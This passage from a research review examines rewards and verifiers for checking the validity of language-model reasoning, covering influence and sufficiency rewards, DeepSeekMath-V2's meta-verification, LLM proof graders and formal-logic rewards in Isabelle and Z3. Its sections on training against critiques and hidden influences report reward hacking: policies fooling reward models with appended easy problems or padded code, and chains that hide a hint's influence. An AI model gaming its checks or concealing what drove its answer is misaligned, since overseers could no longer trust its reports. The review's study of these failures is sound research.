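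| Training reward | Accuracy, 100 problems per dataset | Accuracy, 500 problems per dataset | Correct answers with correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 37.0 | 35.9 | 42.5 |
| Outcome reward alone | 41.8 | 43.6 | 42.5 |
| With CRoS | 46.8 | 44.9 | 42.4 |
| With SR | 43.8 | 40.6 | 37.4 |
| With inserted errors | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| With CIR | 34.2 | 35.4 | 42.1 |
| With truncation, counting changed answers | 34.2 | 34.3 | 48.2 |

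All figures are percentages. CRoS had the highest accuracy in both tests, but its lead over the outcome reward was 5.0 points in the smaller test and only 1.3 in the larger one. SR came second in the smaller test but scored below the outcome reward in the larger one. With 2,500 problems in total, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 1.3-point lead could be due to chance.

CRoS did somewhat better when the test included easier and harder versions of the problems. Averaged over five difficulty levels, it led by 1.7 points with the 4-billion-parameter model and by 3.0 points with the 12-billion-parameter version. However, both models are small and the set of puzzles is narrow.

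CIR's poor result seems to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that it did not reduce accuracy, but they tested the model on the same kinds of task it had trained on, while these datasets were new to it. The training data also matter. When the model trained on number grids alone, CIR reached 43.4 per cent in the smaller test, compared with 39.2 for the outcome reward and 45.0 for CRoS.

The last column of the table is more relevant to validity. It gives the share of correct answers that also had correct reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 judged both in a separate set of responses. CRoS produced more correct answers, but the share of them with correct reasoning was practically the same as for the original model and for the outcome reward alone.

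The result was more favourable for the 12-billion-parameter model, where the proportion rose from 46 per cent with the outcome reward to 51 with CRoS and 54 with inserted errors. None of these figures is reliable evidence of validity on its own, because the judge may also have accepted faulty arguments.

### Influence and validity

How much a chain influences the answer depends on the model that wrote it, but whether its argument is valid does not. For example, a strong model and a weak one could write the same valid solution to the pen problem. If the strong model had almost worked out the answer at the start, its probabilities might be those of chain B in the earlier example, giving a CIR of about 0.001. The weak model might need every step, as in chain A, giving a CIR of about 0.30.

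An invalid step can also determine an answer. Suppose a model writes "4 × 6 = 26" and then "26 − 9 = 17". If changing 26 to 36 makes the model answer 27, the answer depends on the faulty line. CIR and CRoS would score this line the same way as a correct one, because their formulas contain only probabilities of the answer.

Outcome rewards don't always eliminate such steps either. One of Yu and colleagues' MATH problems is to find the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), calculates a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and also gets 4.5. The answer is correct and the final calculation depends on the wrong corners, so a reward for correctness and influence together could give this chain full marks.

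Combining the two rewards may still bring some improvement. If the answer depends on the chain, an error in the chain will often make the answer wrong, and the outcome reward will penalise that error. An outcome reward has much less effect on a chain that the model ignores.

This pressure discourages only errors that change the answer, so it doesn't discourage making two errors that cancel out, or applying a theorem without checking its conditions when the result happens to be right.

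*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) distinguishes soundness, which means following proper standards of reasoning such as logical correctness, from the requirements that the steps be relevant to the answer and that the conclusion depend on the reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) gives experimental evidence for the distinction. Models trained from scratch on chains unrelated to their problems performed about as well as models trained on correct chains. Further reinforcement learning raised accuracy without making the chains more valid.

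### Scoring a chain without its question

Solutions often restate the problem, which may be why best-of-N selection kept most of its benefit when Xu and colleagues removed the question. Training a language model with the sufficiency reward should make more of its reasoning chains self-contained. Removing the question might then change the reward model's scores even less, although the reward model would be the same.

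A self-contained chain may still misread the problem. If GPT-4o-mini follows the solution that gives the pack size as 8, as instructed, it reaches 23 with or without the question, so the solution's SR is 1. But a reward model would need the question to detect the error.

The stricter version of SR doesn't help here. It deletes paraphrases of the question, so it may delete the line where the misreading is easiest to see.

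A chain with an invalid step can also have an SR of 1. In "4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 15", for example, two errors cancel. After 15 is deleted, GPT-4o-mini could calculate 17 both times. The replies would agree, so the SR would be 1, even though the language model answered 15. Also comparing the replies with the language model's answer would catch this case, but not a chain that makes one error and then reasons correctly from it.

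### Rewards for hiding an influence

An ordinary reward model's score depends on the chain as well as the answer, so it can be worse than an outcome reward at encouraging honest reasoning. Chua and Evans (2025) tested this in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They added cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and selected cases in which a model switched to the suggested answer. They then collected pairs of responses with the same answer, where only one response in each pair acknowledged the cue's influence.

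GPT-4o acted as the reward model and rated each response from 0 to 10 for how well it followed instructions. In 65 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model and cue, it gave the higher score to the response that hid the cue's influence. An outcome reward would have scored the two responses equally.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Some of the samples were very small, and the margins of error reached 39 points in this comparison and 49 points in a related comparison of response lengths. The text also gives overall figures of 63 to 71 per cent, which do not fit the detailed results. The Qwen model's overall figure is 71 per cent, but none of its results for individual cues is below 84.

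GPT-4o was also only a stand-in for the reward models that developers had used in training, which Chua and Evans could not access. Its low ratings for honest responses are partly defensible, because "The evidence favours A, but the professor chose B, so the answer is B" is a weak argument that a good checker of validity should mark down. The more serious failure is giving a high rating to a response that invents support for B and never mentions the professor.

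CRoS made models disclose such influences more often. When a hint led Gemma to change a correct answer to a wrong one, its chain acknowledged the hint in 34.0 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent after training with the outcome reward alone. But the model also became more likely to follow misleading hints, scoring 0.218 instead of 0.139 on a measure of this tendency.

One problem is to find the probability of exactly two heads in six coin flips. The model trained with CRoS correctly calculates 0.234375, notes in its reasoning that the hint gives 0.24609375, and changes its answer to match. The model trained with inserted errors writes that 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 equals 0.24609375 and doesn't mention the hint. Both answers are wrong and depend on the hint, but only the reasoning of the model trained with CRoS shows the hint's influence.

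## Verifiers that write out their checks

A generative verifier writes a critique before its verdict, whereas most reward models give only a score. Given the pen solution "4 × 6 = 26. 26 − 9 = 17", it can redo the multiplication, identify the faulty line and reject the solution because of that error. It can also write more about a difficult proof than an easy one, or write several critiques and decide by a vote among their verdicts. General language models prompted to work this way performed best in Pandit and colleagues' test on olympiad proofs.

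The trained form of the method dates from 2024, when *Generative Verifiers* described using next-token prediction, the standard training objective for language models, to teach a model to write checks. Best-of-N selection with these verifiers raised accuracy from 73 to 93.4 per cent on GSM8K and from 5 to 45.3 per cent on a set of algorithmic tasks. Both results measure the accuracy of final answers, so they don't show whether the checks were right.

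A verifier that writes critiques can go wrong in three ways:

- **False alarm:** it rejects a valid proof.
- **Missed error:** it accepts an invalid proof.
- **Correct verdict for a wrong reason:** it rejects an invalid proof but does not identify the real error. For the pen solution above, it might object that 26 − 9 is 16 and never mention the multiplication.

Some papers call a false alarm a "false positive", while others use that term for a missed error.

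### Training a verifier and checking its critiques

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier for mathematical proofs and used it as the reward model for a language model that writes proofs. Rewards based on final answers are of little use here because many proof problems have no final answer to match.

The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs:

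- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap

The verifier sees the problem and the proof, but no reference solution. It lists the issues it finds and then gives a score s′. If the experts' score is s, its reward is

R = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where R_format is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise. For a proof that the experts scored 0, the verifier earns 1 for a score of 0, 0.5 for a score of 0.5 and nothing for a score of 1.

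This reward discourages false alarms and missed errors, but it doesn't depend on the critique. A verifier could invent an error in a flawed proof, give the right score and receive the full reward. An outcome reward likewise doesn't penalize faulty steps.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts graded the verifier's critiques, and the team trained another model to predict those grades. This meta-verifier assesses whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, becomes a third factor in the reward:

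R_V = R_format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

A critique with the right score but an invented error now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. If the improvement is real, two verifiers can be equally accurate even though one gives better reasons, and a test that checks only verdicts would miss the difference. But the meta-verifier that measured the improvement also supplied the reward, so some of the gain could come from critiques that score higher with this particular model without being better. Shao and colleagues report no expert comparison of critiques from before and after training.

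### Training the proof writer

The proof writer, or generator, first learned from the verifier's score alone. When the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward:

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta)

Here s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and R_meta is the quality of the self-assessment. The table gives the reward in five cases, assuming the format is correct and R_meta is 1 wherever the self-assessment agrees with the verifier.

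| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor errors, admitted | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Fatal error, admitted | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal error, denied | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fatal error that the verifier misses | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a fatal error is better than denying it, and fixing it is better still. The last row shows a remaining weakness, since a proof with an error the verifier can't find gets the same reward as a valid proof. Training could therefore make such errors more common.

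Shao and colleagues try to counter this by retraining the verifier on the generator's new proofs. To label a proof, they sample many critiques and have the meta-verifier judge each one that reports an issue. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the critiques with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported issues, the proof gets a 1. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. They state that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures.

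Repeated checking works well for errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If one critique has a 10 per cent chance of finding an error, 64 independent critiques will all miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. If the chance is 1 per cent, they will all miss it 53 per cent of the time. If the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, more critiques can't help. The procedure will label proofs with that error as correct and train the next verifier to accept them.

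The competition results suggest that such blind spots were not common in olympiad problems. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Experts graded the top proof for each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
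| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The system scored 118 out of 120 in that Putnam competition, compared with 90 for the top human. Its proofs for the fully solved problems had all passed all 64 checks. For the other problems, the generator usually identified real faults in its own proof. If the verifier had often missed fatal errors, the search would have stopped at flawed proofs and the experts would have rejected them. However, the evidence covers only 24 problems and one selected proof for each.

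The system beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, but this result is less convincing because the system's own verifier did the grading. Unlike the other two models, the system's generator had been trained to satisfy that verifier.

### General language models as graders

Many developers grade proofs with general language models that have no special training for the task. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six such models on three sets of olympiad-level proofs that language models had written and people had graded. Two were leading commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four were smaller open models, two each from OpenAI's GPT-OSS series and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. Where the human grades ran from 0 to 7, only a 7 counted as correct. The six models had neither a reference solution nor a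 marking scheme.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Averaged over three prompts, the models' scores ranged from 76.6 per cent for the smaller Qwen model to 87.7 per cent for Gemini. The team also ran each check three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models were up to 25 per cent less consistent, a wider gap than in accuracy.

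The prompt mattered more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step evaluation lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 per cent. It nearly eliminated missed errors for most models, but only by making them reject many correct proofs. The prompt therefore affects a generative verifier's strictness much as a threshold does for a numerical score, and users still have to choose how strict the verifier should be.

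Naik and colleagues got better results by combining prompts. They used a coding agent to search for a set of 12 prompts, some for general checks and some for particular faults, such as theorems applied without their conditions. A proof was accepted if it passed at least eight of the 12 checks. On one set of proofs, this raised the smaller Qwen model's balanced accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 per cent and its consistency from 76.8 to 92.0 per cent. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did not work as well.

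Their conclusion that good verification does not require a frontier model depends on which mistakes matter. On the largest set, GPT-OSS-120B with the 12 checks accepted 14 per cent of the flawed proofs, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting. GPT-OSS-120B also rejected fewer valid proofs, so the two models have similar balanced accuracy. A developer who wants to keep invalid proofs out of a training set would still be better off with GPT-5.2.

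*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) also reports that the best cheap open models match frontier models on pass-or-fail verdicts, at 1 to 10 per cent of the cost. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct, but it also rejected more correct proofs.

Giving partial credit is harder. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by a certain number of points. This produced 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in grade most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Two human experts reached 0.76. Every language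 model scored below 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them.

A model can find the errors and still have a low kappa, because it may deduct the wrong number of points. But in a closer comparison of four models, three gave on average 1.4 to 2.2 points too many, even with a vote over 16 attempts, so they were either missing errors or treating them as minor.

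Ospanov and colleagues also had four reward models choose the best of the 16 critiques. This beat voting in only 2 of the 16 combinations of reward model and grader. Their own method worked better for most graders. It has a language model write a justification for every grade from 0 to 7 and then judge which justification is fairest. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the experts rose to 0.63, from at most 0.46 with voting.

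### Correct verdicts for wrong reasons

If a model can argue for any grade on request, a detailed critique is weak evidence that it checked the proof. Comparing the critique with the errors that experts found gives better evidence.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *AdvancedMathBench* for 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. Experts read each proof to the end, marked the first fatal error and listed smaller faults separately. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then compared each verifier's critique with the experts' notes. It is a poor verifier on its own, but it agreed with experts 96.7 per cent of the time when given their notes.

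The table gives the results in per cent for six of the 11 verifiers. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of correct rejections that lacked an adequate reason.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for an adequate reason | Rejections without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 | 21 |
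| GPT-5.2 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 50.8 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 8 |

GPT-5.5 rejected nearly three quarters of the invalid proofs, but in a quarter of those cases its critique did not match the experts' account of what was wrong. Some of these critiques were incomplete rather than false.

Strictness explains part of the mismatch. GPT-5.5 rejected 21 per cent of the valid proofs, almost always because it was too strict about conventional omissions or notation. It missed the real error in 45 per cent of the invalid proofs. If it had objected to those at the same rate, it would have rejected about 9 per cent of all the invalid proofs for a wrong reason, but the actual figure is 18 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 rarely objected to anything, so most of its rejections were for good reasons, but it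 accepted 62 per cent of the invalid proofs.

Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which a verifier had given conflicting verdicts on repeated checks, so these proofs are harder to judge than a random sample would be. This probably explains part of why Naik and colleagues' figures are higher.

The comparison is also much less informative about acceptances. Adding the check on reasons barely changed the figures for valid proofs, because they contain no error for the verifier to identify. A verifier could get full marks on valid proofs by writing "every step follows" without reading them.

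Of the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, 74 contained what Kong and colleagues call reasoning errors, a category that includes unjustified leaps and circular arguments but also false claims and miscalculations. They infer that verifiers do poorly when they must examine an argument as a whole. But reasoning errors may have been the most common kind across all the invalid proofs tested, in which case they would make up most of the missed errors even if they were no harder to find.

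Naik and colleagues found two common patterns in the critiques verifiers wrote when they accepted flawed proofs. In one, the verifier repeated the faulty reasoning and declared it correct. In the other, it supplied a missing argument and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there.

The earlier example gave a bad reason for a true conclusion, "24 is above 9 and 9 is odd, so an odd number of pens is left". A verifier might write, "24 is even and 9 is odd, so the difference is odd. This step is correct." It has replaced the solution's invalid argument with a valid one and then accepted the original step. Making this mistake takes some mathematical ability, so a stronger model could be more prone to it unless its instructions or training forbid such repairs. One of Naik and colleagues' prompts uses this habit by telling the verifier to repair the proof and reject it if it needed specific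 changes.

The researchers also tested whether verifiers found the right errors. They tried 12 strict prompts on 140 flawed proofs and counted an error as found if the verifier detected it with any of the prompts. GPT-OSS-20B found 137, and 85.4 per cent of its detections matched the annotated error. The smaller Qwen model found 90, and 84.6 per cent of its detections matched. These results somewhat overstate the verifiers' ability, because the strict prompts also led them to reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs. GPT-5 Mini had annotated the errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of its annotations.

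Some developers train verifiers without rewarding good reasons. *ProofVerifier* (2026) describes training on more than 20,000 examples with a reward that depends only on the final verdict, as in the first stage of DeepSeek's method. Kong and colleagues compared rewarding only the verdict with rewarding both the verdict and the reasons, using a 35-billion-parameter model. The model rejected 67.3 per cent of the invalid proofs with the first reward and 72.1 per cent with the second. The test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

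### Expanding a proof step by step

A verifier that has to write out the reasoning behind each step has less room to pass over a gap. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built a system that splits a proof into steps and tries to expand each one in more detail without changing its argument. For each step, the system must list:

- Γ, the facts it takes from earlier in the proof
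- Σ, the results it takes from outside
- T, the elementary rules it uses

The step passes if its conclusion, a, follows from the listed facts and results under those rules, written Γ ∪ Σ ⊢_T a. This is close to the definition of logical validity, except that a language model decides whether the conclusion follows.

Each step starts as open. It becomes verified if the expansion succeeds and every outside result has a proof or a precise source. It becomes flawed only if the system finds a specific error and confirms it on a second check. The system accepts a proof when all the steps are verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

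Sun tested the system on 21 proofs from FirstProof, a public challenge with research-level problems. Experts had judged 11 valid and 10 invalid. For an invalid proof, the system also had to identify a faulty step. The table gives the number of proofs judged correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Valid proofs (11) | Invalid proofs (10) | Total (21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
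| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Codex 5.4, Sun's system | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The system rejected all ten invalid proofs but failed to verify three valid ones. Checking sentence by sentence without the lists got the same number of proofs right, with one more missed error and one fewer false alarm. The results give some support to checking in small pieces, but hardly any to keeping the lists. Ten out of ten is not conclusive on such a small test set, because a verifier that missed a quarter of all invalid proofs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of rejecting ten in a row.

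The three failures on valid proofs show how much a verdict depends on what counts as a premise. In two of them, the proof inverted numbers that specialists assume are positive but that its stated assumptions allowed to be zero. By the strict definition, the step does not follow from those assumptions, so the system's objection had some merit, but the step is valid if the usual convention is added as a premise. Human reviewers routinely fill in such conventions, and a verifier needs to do the same without filling in the missing parts of a bad argument.

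The underlying model may also have seen the problems during training. Sun discarded runs in which the system had looked at FirstProof material, but this doesn't rule out earlier exposure. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when told to look for flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussions of the problems, but did not test this. If it had not, the result would mean that a single prompt outperformed the whole system.

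### Training against a written critique

A generative verifier has to withstand optimisation if developers use it as a reward. Rahman and colleagues' reward model wrote out its checks, but their policy still learned to append an easy problem for it to score. In an experiment in *Gaia2* (2026), a software agent similarly learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the language model judging it to pass failed attempts. Adding a check on style stopped this.

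*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines how much a better verifier helps. Language models trained on medical and scientific questions, and a verifier decided which items of a marking scheme each answer satisfied. The weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the reference verdicts of a panel of other models 76 to 82 per cent of the time, and the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed 92 per cent of the time. In one comparison, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200, while the model trained with the stronger one was still improving at the end. Even the stronger verifier kept giving new credit that the panel rejected.

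DeepSeek's competition results are the best evidence that this kind of training can work for proofs. But Shao and colleagues do not report how often their verifier missed errors as the generator improved. Their final search also selected proofs that had passed 64 checks, which filters out many errors that a single check would miss. Experts could measure the effect of training itself by grading a random sample of the proofs the verifier accepted at each stage. If the share of invalid proofs rose, the generator would be learning to write errors the verifier can't find.

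## Checking steps with formal logic

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is much harder to fool than a language model that writes critiques. It is a program that checks proofs in a formal language and accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so confident wording can't affect the result.

Developers can use this check as a reward. But most reasoning is in ordinary language, so a person or a language model has to translate it into formal logic first, and a bad translation can make a valid argument fail or an invalid one pass.

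### What a proof assistant certifies

A proof assistant certifies that a formal conclusion follows from formal premises. It does not check whether the premises are true, or whether the formulas mean the same as the original sentences. Take the rose argument from the discussion of belief bias: *All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.* In first-order logic, where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then", it becomes:

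- Premise 1: ∀x (Flower(x) → NeedsWater(x))
- Premise 2: ∀x (Rose(x) → NeedsWater(x))
- Conclusion: ∀x (Rose(x) → Flower(x))

In a world whose only object is a rose that needs water but is not a flower, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. The argument therefore has no proof, and the proof assistant will reject any attempt at one, even though real roses are flowers.

Suppose the translator reverses the first premise and writes ∀x (NeedsWater(x) → Flower(x)), which means that everything that needs water is a flower. The conclusion now follows, so the proof assistant correctly accepts the argument, but this argument differs from the original and has a false premise.

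A translation can also go wrong even when every symbol seems to match the text. An earlier example gave a bad reason for a true statement about Maya's pens: "24 is above 9 and 9 is odd, so an odd number of pens is left." A translator might write the premises as 24 > 9 and Odd(9), and the conclusion as Odd(24 − 9). A prover can calculate that 24 − 9 is 15 and accept the step without using the stated reason. To test the reason, the translator has to replace 24 with a variable n. The step then fails, because n could be an odd number such as 25.

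### A reward from translated steps

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2026) based its reward on Isabelle. It used about 6,000 problems from eight collections on logic and on whether one sentence implies another. Qwen3-8B wrote five responses to each problem and GPT-4o wrote three. Each step in a response had to state its premises, any implicit assumption it needed, and its conclusion.

The score for a step has two parts:

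- **Premise validity** measures whether the step's premises come from the problem. The team compares each premise with every sentence in the problem, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and takes the closest match. If a step has several premises, they average the results.
- **Logic validity** comes from Isabelle. A language model translates the step, and the score is 1 if Isabelle can prove the conclusion and 0 if it can't. If the translation breaks Isabelle's grammar, the score is instead the average probability that a language model gives to the words of the inference.

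The reasoning score is the average of these two parts over all steps. The final score gives equal weight to the reasoning and the answer:

score = 0.5 × reasoning score + 0.5 × answer

where the answer counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (The published formula also divides this by two, but the reported scores run up to 1.)

The table gives the scores of four invented responses, each with a premise validity of 0.9 throughout.

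| Response | Logic validity of each step | Reasoning score | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps proved | 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.975 |
| No step translates properly | 0.9 | 0.90 | right | 0.950 |
| No step proved | 0 | 0.45 | right | 0.725 |
| All steps proved | 1 | 0.95 | wrong | 0.475 |

A right answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so good logic can never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. The second row shows a more serious weakness. A response that Isabelle can't read scores nearly as much as one it has proved, and far more than one with failed proofs.

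A zero also does not show that no proof exists, because Isabelle's automatic methods may have failed to find one that does.

The premise check is approximate too. "A pack holds 8 pens" and "a pack holds 6 pens" would probably have very similar embeddings, so the check could easily miss a misread number.

### Adding unstated premises

Ordinary arguments leave out facts everyone knows, such as that a dad is a father. A prover treats "dad" and "father" as unrelated words unless a premise connects them. Xu, Fei and colleagues therefore have the language model write down such assumptions, a procedure they call soft unification.

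If a response still fails, they can send Isabelle's error message back to the language model, which rewrites the assumptions until the proof succeeds or it reaches a limit. They do this for two responses per problem. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Version of the reasoning | Correct Isabelle syntax | Inference proved |
|---|---|---|
| Without added assumptions | 13.5 | 11.9 |
| With added assumptions | 39.5 | 27.3 |
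| After rewriting | 72.6 | 50.8 |

About 60 per cent of the translations with added assumptions had faulty syntax before rewriting, so their logic scores came from word probabilities instead of a formal check. After rewriting, this was still true of 27 per cent.

The added assumptions also make a successful proof less meaningful. In the paper's example, the premise is that a man gives a speech at a costume party, and the conclusion is that he is public speaking. The first assumption, that someone who gives a speech is speaking, was not enough to prove this. The language model replaced it with "If a man gives a speech, that means he is public speaking", and the proof succeeded. This assumption is reasonable, but it contains the whole inference that the prover was supposed to check.

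Any argument can pass this way. If the premises are P and the conclusion is C, adding "if P then C" always makes the argument valid. The rose argument needs only the assumption "roses are flowers", which is true and sounds like common knowledge. With that addition, the prover would accept a standard example of a fallacy. The prompt asks for assumptions that are reasonable in context, but the reward formula doesn't check this, so the judgement is left to the language model.

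Xu, Fei and colleagues looked at 300 cases and found that proofs failed mainly because some inferences were invalid and others seemed valid but lacked a premise. Rewriting helps when a premise is missing. To check that it does not also make invalid inferences pass, they could apply it to arguments known to be invalid and count how many pass.

### Results of training on the scores

The team used the scores to choose training data, not as a live reward. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to imitate the highest-scoring response to each problem, then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer that response to the lowest-scoring one. Whenever the responses to a problem include both right and wrong answers, this second stage contrasts a right answer with a wrong one, so it teaches little about logic specifically.

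For comparison, Llama was trained on the same problems with other ways of scoring responses. Several of the published averages don't match the scores they summarise, so the table also gives averages calculated from the eight test results.

| Scoring method | Published average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama model) | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 60.2 | 62.4 |
| Word probabilities | 64.3 | 64.2 |
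| Reward model applied to each step | 66.0 | 67.3 |
| LogicReward | 71.4 | 68.9 |

The recalculated gain over the original model is 7.7 points instead of the published 11.0, and the lead over the reward model shrinks from 5.4 points to 1.5. With at most 2,400 test questions, each average has a standard error of about 1 point, so the 1.5-point lead could be due to chance. For Qwen, the error understated the gain, which is 5.7 points instead of the published 3.2.

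An experiment that left the answer out of the score is a better test of the logic signal. LogicReward reached 64.3 per cent, compared with 63.3 for word probabilities and 62.3 for the reward model. Isabelle therefore added little over word probabilities, the simplest alternative, perhaps because so many steps were never formally checked.

On tasks that were not in the training data, most of the improvement also came from rewarding right answers:

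| Test | Original Llama | Answer only | LogicReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (one task) | 50.1 | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| GSM8K | 79.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 50.5 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

The most direct evidence about validity comes from human review. The team checked a sample of 100 correct answers for invalid inferences, misused premises, missing steps and similar faults. They judged the reasoning sound in 68 per cent of the trained model's answers, compared with 57 per cent for Qwen3-8B and 43 per cent for a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size. If they read 100 answers from each model, the 11-point lead over Qwen has a standard error of about 7 points. The result is encouraging, but a larger sample could easily change it.

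### Formal labels for a learned reward model

Another approach uses formal tools only to label training data. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called FoVer. Language models write formal solutions to problems that are already in formal language, so no ordinary argument has to be translated and there is no risk of mistranslation. A formal tool marks each step as correct or incorrect, and a process reward model learns from these labels. The trained model then scores ordinary prose without the tool.

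Half of the labels come from Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. To test a step, Z3 checks the step's premises together with the negation of its conclusion. If they can't all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises.

Suppose a problem gives three facts: if it rained, the pitch is wet; if the pitch is wet, the match is off; and it rained. A solution then takes two steps:

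1. It rained, and if it rained, the pitch is wet. So the pitch is wet.
2. The pitch is wet, and if it rained, the pitch is wet. So the match is off.

For the first step, Z3 looks for a case in which it rained, the rule holds and the pitch is dry. There is none, so the step is correct. For the second, it looks for a case in which the pitch is wet, the rule about rain holds and the match is on. Such a case exists, so the step is incorrect.

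The second step's conclusion is true, since the three facts imply that the match is off. The step fails because it cites the wrong rule. Chi and Wang's procedure for ordinary errors would have discarded such an example, but FoVer can label it as an error. A reward model needs labels like this to learn validity separately from truth.

The full dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them incorrect. Z3 labelled 20,000 steps from logic problems, and Isabelle labelled 20,000 from formal proofs that check answers to grade-school word problems. Kamoi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on these steps.

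They measured how well the models recognise faulty steps in ProcessBench, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The table also shows the accuracy of the answers the models selected from seven candidates.

| Test | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
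|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, steps ranked correctly | 67.4 | 77.3 | 75.9 | 85.8 |
| Selection, logic problems | 48.9 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Selection, mathematics | 53.0 | 54.7 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Selection, whether one sentence implies another | 47.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 58.4 |

The ProcessBench results show that training on formal steps can help a model assess reasoning written in prose, including olympiad solutions much harder than its training problems. But the baseline was a language model with no training as a reward model, so some of the gain may come from practice in labelling steps. Comparing the trained model with one trained on the same steps but with less accurate labels would show how much the formal tools contributed.

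The learned model can score any written step without translating it, but it loses the guarantee that formal checking provides. After training, the Qwen version still ranks an incorrect step above a correct one about 14 per cent of the time, and nothing stops a language model from learning to exploit these mistakes. *VeriBound* (2026), a theoretical paper, raises the same problem. It asks why training on formally verified labels should carry over to tasks that no formal tool can check, and points out that there were no bounds on the expected error on those tasks.

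The model may also apply formal standards too strictly. One solution rounded x < 245/45 to x < 5.44, and the reward model scored this step 1.00 before training and 0.68 after. The step is formally invalid, because 5.442 satisfies the first inequality but not the second. However, x had to be an integer, so the rounding did not change its possible values.

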